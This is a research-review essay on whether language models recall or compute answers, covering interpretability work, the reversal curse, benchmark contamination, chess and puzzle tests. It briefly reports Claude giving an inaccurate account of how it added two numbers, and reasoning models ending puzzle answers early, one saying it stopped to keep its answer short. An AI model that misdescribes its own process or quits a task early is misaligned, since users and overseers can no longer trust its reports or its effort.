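Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of such a method. They first looked for reasons the original network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. To an untrained network, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only a rough map of space, so it couldn't measure distance well enough to calculate a force that depends on it.

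Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so the researchers added random noise to the training inputs to make the networks more robust. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

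Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show where the planet is and how it is moving, but they are too few to fit an ellipse. With 100 positions, fitting an ellipse is possible and more accurate than Newton's method, because it averages out noise. The networks with the longer history predicted better. So a network may arrive at Kepler's method because it suits the task, even though Newton's would be more useful elsewhere.

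This weakens the orbit study as evidence that transformers can't learn physical laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and chose the two-position limit to fit it. A scientist who doesn't yet know the law could not restrict the network this way. They also used a simpler version of the task and looked for forces with probes, which is a more lenient test than asking the network to apply a law to new problems.

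### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. They invented 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that put the description first. They then wrote each fact in 30 wordings and trained GPT-3 further on them.

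GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that used the description when its training sentences put the description before the name, but for 0% when they put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also trained on other facts written in both orders.

Models may learn the association in only one direction because of how pretraining works. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" raises the probability of the description after the name, but it does not directly reward a higher probability for the name after the description.

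A similar gap appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training had the same weakness.

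The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A from a prompt containing the sentence "A is B", so it has the general rule but doesn't apply it to facts when it learns them in training. This fits Sutskever's position better than Kambhampati's, because the models can reason in both directions but don't learn durably in both. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares giving a model information in the prompt with finetuning the model on it, in a controlled study.

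The reversal curse also depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned to fill gaps in text as well as to continue it, got about 80% on one reversal task where Llama got 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their results on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one direction.

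These experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-3 was already about three years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The warning about tests still applies. A model that answers "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" has shown that it can retrieve one association, but the result may be very different when the question is asked the other way round.

### False sums and correct addition

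A single network can both store answers and calculate them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them false answers. One false example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a false answer was wrong, so the network could not get any part of it by adding.

The network learned to add first. By step 4,000, it gave the true sum for almost every falsely labelled problem, although the training data had never contained those answers. It began to memorise the false answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and also got nearly all new sums right. This order is the reverse of grokking, where memorisation came first.

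Even when the finished network output a memorised false answer, it was still partly calculating the true one. Du and colleagues converted the activations after each of its four layers directly into a prediction of the first digit. After the third layer, this prediction matched the true sum about half the time and the false answer about 10% of the time. After the last layer, it almost always matched the false answer.

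Small changes were enough for the network to memorise wrong answers. One important unit had been active when a sum lay between 7,000 and 9,000. The network had to memorise 6,108 as the answer to 3,536 + 4,028, although the correct answer is 7,564. In the finished network, that unit's activity for this problem had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums was largely unchanged. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations throughout the relevant layers, the network lost many of its memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

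They found the same dependence in a task with invented people, where a question might ask who Adam's mentor has a crush on. A network has to identify the mentor to reason out the answer, but not to recite a false answer it has memorised. Yet removing the mentor's identity from the activations also made the network worse at reciting false answers, so its memorisation relied on its reasoning.

This is an example of benign overfitting. It also shows a limit of extraction tests. Getting this network to output 7143 would prove that it had memorised that answer, but the network can still add. Du and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently, and that generalisation would collapse if enough training answers were false.

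### Facts learned by rote

In Du and colleagues' network, memorisation was built on a general method. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) reversed this order in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* by having models memorise first. They invented pairs of names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, and trained language models to produce the second name when given the first followed by a meaningless marker. Nothing in the training data at this stage indicated how the two people were related. They then trained the models briefly on some of the pairs with an ordinary question, "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

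This second stage made the other pairs usable too. A model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised 100 pairs for each of five relations, including a person's mother, a book's author and a country's capital. It then trained once on half of the pairs, with one wording per relation. Its accuracy on questions in new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though it gave the right answers higher probabilities in languages closer to English. The model did not give the memorised names in response to unrelated questions, so it hadn't simply learned to say the second name whenever it saw the first.

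More thorough memorisation led to better generalisation. In a test with invented authors, a model that made three passes through the pairs in the first stage later answered 35% of newly worded questions correctly. With 20 passes, it answered 98% correctly. In another run, training on a single pair in the second stage was enough to reach about 76%.

These results contradict the idea that whatever a model learns by rote stays tied to its original wording. But the models already knew English and several other languages, and had learned from ordinary text what a mother is. They mainly had to learn that the marker meant "mother", and could then rely on what they already knew. Wu and colleagues therefore showed that models can connect stored facts to general knowledge, but not that they can build general knowledge from stored facts. The questions also gave the first name and asked for the second,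 so the models' success is consistent with the reversal curse.

### Step-by-step reasoning outside the training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the same approach to reasoning models' written steps. Its hypothesis, which is close to Kambhampati's view, is that a model produces steps resembling those in its training data, and that its success depends on how much the new question differs from that data. To test this, Zhao and co-authors trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, then varied the task, the length and the format. In school arithmetic, these changes might mean asking for division after teaching only multiplication, using longer numbers, or writing the problem in words. They found that reasoning broke down beyond the training data and called it "a brittle mirage".

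Small models trained on artificial data may not represent large ones, as Nanda and colleagues and Du and colleagues acknowledge about their own findings. Anyone who dismisses the mirage study for this reason cannot consistently cite grokking or Othello as proof that commercial models calculate. Size is less of a problem for the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues found in a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, or for rote learning, which Wu and colleagues tested in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

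The narrowness of the training data may matter more than the size of the model. A small network trained on problems in only one format does not need to separate the method from the format. A large language model has been trained on arithmetic in digits, words, tables and program code, so it may easily handle a change of format that makes the small network fail. This is essentially Amodei's argument that broad training produces generalisation.

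Zhao and co-authors could answer that broad training only moves the boundary further out, and reasoning will still fail beyond it. If the boundary is far enough out, the failures would rarely affect ordinary users but would matter a great deal in research, where the problems are new by definition. A small artificial experiment can only show which kinds of change are worth trying on a commercial model, not where that model's boundary lies.

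## Looking inside models for recalled and computed answers

Researchers with access to a commercial model's parameters can look for the calculation in the model itself. Nanda and colleagues found almost the whole calculation in their small adding network, but that network did only one task. A language model uses the same billions of parameters for French grammar, capital cities and subtraction, so researchers first have to find the few parts that contributed to a particular answer.

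### How researchers trace an answer

A network contains neurons, small units that each compute one number. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second network, trained to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. This "replacement model" has 30 million features in place of neurons. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

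For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues diagrammed the steps from prompt to answer by calculating how strongly the active features raised or lowered the activity of later features and the probability of the answer. The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or activated the same features in Claude and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Li and colleagues had run the same kind of test when they altered a disc in their Othello network.

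### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The estimate is 3 too low, but the two results together still give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

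Claude recalls the last digit. Like most people, it has memorised that adding a 6 and a 9 gives a number ending in 5. But a table of 100 digit pairs is enough to give the last digit of every possible sum, and Claude still has to combine that digit with an estimate of the sum's size. It therefore computes the answer from small facts it recalls.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features active during the sum show no such procedure. Claude presumably learned this explanation from texts in which people describe how they add. This supports Kambhampati's warning against treating a model's written steps as a report of how it reached an answer, though Claude did calculate this one.

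Claude also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in texts that contain no plus sign. In one list of references, Claude had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, with the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. The year would not have changed in this way if Claude had simply memorised the reference. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict when an observation that began at minute 6 would end.

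### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that became active between those for Dallas and those for Austin, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

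They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones that Claude uses for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. If Claude had relied only on a memorised sentence about Dallas, swapping the state features would not have produced California's capital.

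Both steps are recall, since nobody can calculate that Austin is the capital of Texas. The computation consists of using the result of the first recall as the input to the second. A model that can chain facts this way can answer questions whose answers nobody has written down. But the diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Claude used a memorised association as well as the two-step route.

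These examples show that a commercial model can compute answers, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Even those explanations cover a small part of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces Claude's activity imperfectly. It also copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. The changed answers are stronger evidence than the diagrams because they occurred in Claude itself, but the researchers sometimes had to force features far beyond their normal activity to get an effect.

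### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found less orderly arithmetic in four other models, which had between 6 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers concentrated on Llama 3 8B, giving it problems such as 226 − 68 and replacing parts of its activity with activity from other problems to see which parts affected the answer. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

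Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule identifies the answer, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. All three neurons would raise the score of only one number, 158, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68.

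Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off every neuron that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because other rules also led to them. When the researchers switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further.

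This collection of rules differs from both a lookup table and the schoolbook algorithm. A lookup table needs an entry for every problem, but the rule for answers between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 of the roughly 500,000 subtractions that use whole numbers up to 1,000 and don't give a negative answer. Those 26,000 include many that the model has probably never seen. The schoolbook algorithm repeats the same few steps column by column, borrowing where needed, and works for numbers of any length. The model's rules have no fixed order, and the model gives the right answer only if their combined effect is strong enough. On problems that Llama got wrong, plenty of rules applied, but together they raised the score of the right answer slightly less than on problems it got right.

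Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia 6.9B, from different points in its training. The rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there. So they were not a late replacement for memorised answers of the kind seen in grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it, much as Nanda and colleagues' network added angles. The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Position along a spiral can represent a number's approximate size, and the angle around it can represent the last digit, so a neuron that responded to either one would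 look like a rule of thumb.

Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they chose the types of rule themselves, and that people may overlook patterns that a model uses but a person would not think of. The models they studied receive a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. A model that reads separate digits might learn something closer to the schoolbook method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, showed that a small model of this kind, trained on six-digit sums, can learn to add accurately.

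### Removing the weights used for recitation

Tracing explains one answer at a time. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to separate the weights a model uses to reproduce memorised text from those it uses for many different inputs. They then removed the first group to see which abilities got worse.

They separated the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Moving the weights in one direction might ruin the recitation of a single passage and affect nothing else. If the curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for 999 others, the average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages has an average ten times higher. Weights that serve one memorised passage therefore have low average curvature, even though that passage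 depends on them.

To apply this, Merullo and colleagues split each table of weights W into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of component ij is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ

Each component responds to one pattern in its input, vⱼ, and writes one pattern to its output, uᵢ. The component's size is Cᵢⱼ. The number μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across a sample of ordinary text, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. In three of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature and removed the rest.

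Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of passages from its training data word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
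| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model's logical reasoning hardly changed, and sometimes improved, when its ability to recite training text collapsed. This suggests that the reasoning did not depend on recitation. One of the logic tests used an invented language whose rules appeared only in the prompt.

Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one school problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still follow the method but could no longer do the final sum. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations, that the model memorised many sums or that it calculates them with precise components it rarely uses for anything else.

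Nikankin and colleagues' findings make the second explanation plausible. Most text contains no subtraction, so a component that helps with thousands of subtractions would still have a low average curvature. The results for facts also suggest that the method partly sorts components by how often the model needs them. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Sensitivity to the edit therefore does not prove that a model memorised its answers.

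A test on an image network provides a clearer check of the method, because the researchers knew what the network had memorised. They had given 10% of its training images random labels. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned to recognise many of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had overridden the correct answers.

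The separation was less clean in the language model, whose average loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.18. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training could bring memorised text back. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related curvature measure can reveal when an image-generating model starts to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

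### Intermediate results that a model can put into words

The Dallas example was a single success, but a later method let Anthropic's researchers test many such questions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activity inside a model that makes it more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later. They measured this effect for every token in the vocabulary and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at any layer into a list of words that the model is more likely to use.

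In one test, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the model output only "8". When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate step in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

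The activity for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would just replace one answer with another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, so the model was using "spider" before it had worked out "8". The failed swaps are harder to explain. The model may have used a memorised shortcut, or the lens may have captured the concept badly.

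The lens also shows longer calculations. Before Opus 4.5 wrote anything in response to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list, followed several layers later by 42 and finally by 49. Rules of thumb may still produce each result, but the model passes one result to the next step, as in a general procedure.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active of these word-related patterns at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on finding answers in a supplied text. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This suggests that the written steps can hold intermediate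 results that the model would otherwise have to keep internally, so in these problems they probably do more than help it recall information.

However, the edit does not neatly separate recall from reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need these patterns, yet the edited model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku model. Some trivia questions may need an intermediate step, but the researchers could not tell from the score whether they do.

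The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic developed the method and ran the main experiments on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check but much less than an independent replication. The traced calculations take at most a few steps to reach a number or a word. A proof that takes a model days to write may combine thousands of such steps, and its success also depends on how the model chooses which steps to try.

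## Tests with new or altered questions

Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a method by asking it questions whose answers it can't have stored. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters or training data, so it works even on the most capable commercial models. But the questions in many well-known tests are no longer new to models.

### How leaked questions inflate a score

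Suppose a model can answer 50% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the questions in a test were in its training data and it always gets those right. It will score 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. In general, if c is the leaked share and a is the model's true ability:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

The leak adds c × (1 − a) to a model's score, so it helps weak models most. With the same 30% leaked, a model with a true ability of 90% scores 93%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 28.

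The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, so outsiders search the web instead and assume that models were trained on what they find. Researchers can also hide one of the answer options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it, which is hard for a model that wasn't trained on the question.

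Another check is to compare a model's results on questions written before and after its training data ended. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made a similar comparison using the AIME mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, which suggests that the models had trained on the older questions. The evidence is modest because each year's competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 percentage points.

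### Leaked questions in MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

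Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about 4 percentage points to an average score of 74%. They calculated this rather than measuring it, multiplying the score by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. The formula above gives a similar figure. If models had seen all the flagged questions and always answered them correctly, their true ability would be about 70%. A web search can miss leaks, but a leak of this size would not make a poor model score like an expert.

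In the hidden-option test, Reddy and Karmakar removed a wrong answer, told the model which answer was right and asked for the missing text. On average, the models reproduced the exact text 14.2% of the time. The paper's headline figure is 72.5% because it also includes questions where a model supplied half the words of the hidden option or guessed one hidden word in the question. A model could often do that without having seen the question. If a question asks which planet is closest to the sun and three of the options are Mercury, Venus and Earth, the fourth may well be Mars. Reddy and Karmakar did not run the same test on newly written questions, which would have shown how often models succeed by guessing.

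They also had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described things indirectly instead of naming them. Qwen3-235B, the best model on the original questions, fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect versions. GPT-4o did better on its own paraphrases than on the originals. No people took the reworded test, and indirect descriptions may make the questions harder for people too.

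DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2% on the original questions looks like an error, since guessing would give 25% and its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the low score to an unusual form of memorisation, but their program more likely misread the model's answers.

### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its solution has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

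OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some problems, all three reproduced the human programmers' fix or distinctive details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID number of a problem about user names and produced the correct fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI selected these examples and does not estimate how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

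Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved none of them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement through skill alone. A model that has memorized the original fix can score higher because it can reproduce the names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter and linked it to a later version of the software.

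Among the top scores, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### Code models that tolerate changes

Contamination does not always have a visible effect. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. At each step, they paraphrased the written instructions more heavily or randomly renamed more of the variables in a program. Their measure, memorisation advantage, is the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. If a model's score goes from 0.9 to 0.85 to 0.3, its memorisation advantage is 0.55.

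The model StarCoder had a memorisation advantage of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. It showed no comparable advantage on the CodeContest problems, which were also in its training data. So training on a test does not always make a model sensitive to changes in it.

Researchers had long suspected that two other benchmarks were contaminated, but the models had a low memorisation advantage on both. The advantage was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair tests. It was below 0.1 for every model on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws.

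Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from such code, or may have seen an example so often that they recognise it despite small changes. A model that does badly on the original question also has little room to do worse on an altered one. A small drop in score is therefore good evidence of a general method only if the model did well on the original question and the changes were large enough that it could not simply recognise the question.

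### Altered arithmetic

Two older studies made altered questions a popular way to test reasoning. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and co-authors changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much worse in base nine, though still far better than guessing.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, though the strongest lost little. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered scores more. In one problem, the question was how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, and a remark was added that five of them were smaller than average. The correct total was 190, but some models subtracted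 the five small ones and answered 185. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points on problems with such remarks, and some weaker models lost far more.

Reasoning models have since become much better at unusual versions of familiar tasks. Thomas McCoy and co-authors found in 2024 that o1 far outperformed earlier models at tasks such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better on common tasks than on rare ones. A current model that solves research-level mathematics problems is unlikely to struggle with new numbers in a school problem. It is less clear whether an irrelevant remark can still mislead it, because ignoring the remark requires judging what is relevant to the question.

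A drop in accuracy after a question is changed shows that a model depends on the question's familiar form, but the model may still have learned something general. If GPT-4 had only looked up stored sums, its accuracy on base-nine addition would have been close to zero.

People depend on familiar forms too. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that about three-quarters of their students chose correctly when the rule concerned the legal drinking age, but almost none did when it concerned letters and numbers, although the logic was the same. As with Ruzzetti and colleagues' synonym tests, we would have to give people the same questions to know whether a model's drop in score is unusual.

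### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a question is without access to the training data, because databases record which positions have occurred in games. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known openings that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side, leaving out any position in the database. For the rest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

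The models suggested legal moves less often as the positions became less familiar:

| Model | Well-known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 98% | 83% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 99.8% | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 88% |

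The GPT figures come from tests with a slightly different notation for the moves, so small differences between companies' models mean little. Claude's result for random placement understates how well it did, because in 40% of those positions it began by writing out its reasoning and reached the answer length limit. Excluding those positions, 46% of its moves were legal.

The quality of the moves also fell. Pleiss and colleagues compared each move with the one a strong chess program recommended and measured the loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 9 centipawns in the openings, 70 after random moves and 186 when the pieces were placed at random. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in the positions with randomly placed pieces were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

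Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A model that had fully learned the rules should take longer over a strange position but still play legally. They also suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, since it reduced GPT-5's losses by 77% in the openings but by only 65% when the pieces were placed randomly.

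The second conclusion is weaker. In positions with randomly placed pieces, reasoning raised the share of GPT-5's moves that were legal from 35% to 88%, and move quality also improved most there in absolute terms. Nobody had recorded these positions, so the model could not have retrieved a move for them. The reasoning must have helped it apply the rules to a new board, though not reliably.

The illegal moves also have a more specific cause than unfamiliarity, which is failure to deal with check. The player to move was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions but in only 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves are illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning suggested illegal moves in 22% of the randomly placed positions with a check, but in only 0.9% of those without one. For this model, at least, check was largely the problem. Weaker models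 had a broader problem. Even when there was no check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% after random moves to 52% with random placement.

No people took the test. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that chess masters remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but lose that advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. People would therefore probably find weaker moves in these positions too. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would still follow the rules, and cite an experiment in which players detected checks with an error rate below 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation. But that task was simplified, while the models had to reconstruct the board from a line of text. A fair comparison would give people the same text and no board.

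### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made puzzles larger rather than more unusual. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. The same simple procedure works for any number of disks.

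The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this and three other puzzles. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size.

This is evidence against a general method for several reasons. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond the rules in the prompt, and a model that had learned the procedure could apply it to more disks. Near the point of collapse, reasoning models started writing less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room left. The models also did no better when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the algorithm.

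Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection is clearly correct. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers included such cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the limit on a model's output, but this can't explain most of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 8 disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that models end their answers early. At least one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long.

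When Lawsen asked for a computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the general procedure, but they may have memorised it rather than worked it out, because textbooks have printed such programs for decades.

A low error rate is enough to produce a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and almost never with 10. This would also explain why the algorithm did not help, since a model that slips while carrying out a procedure gains little from reading it again. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

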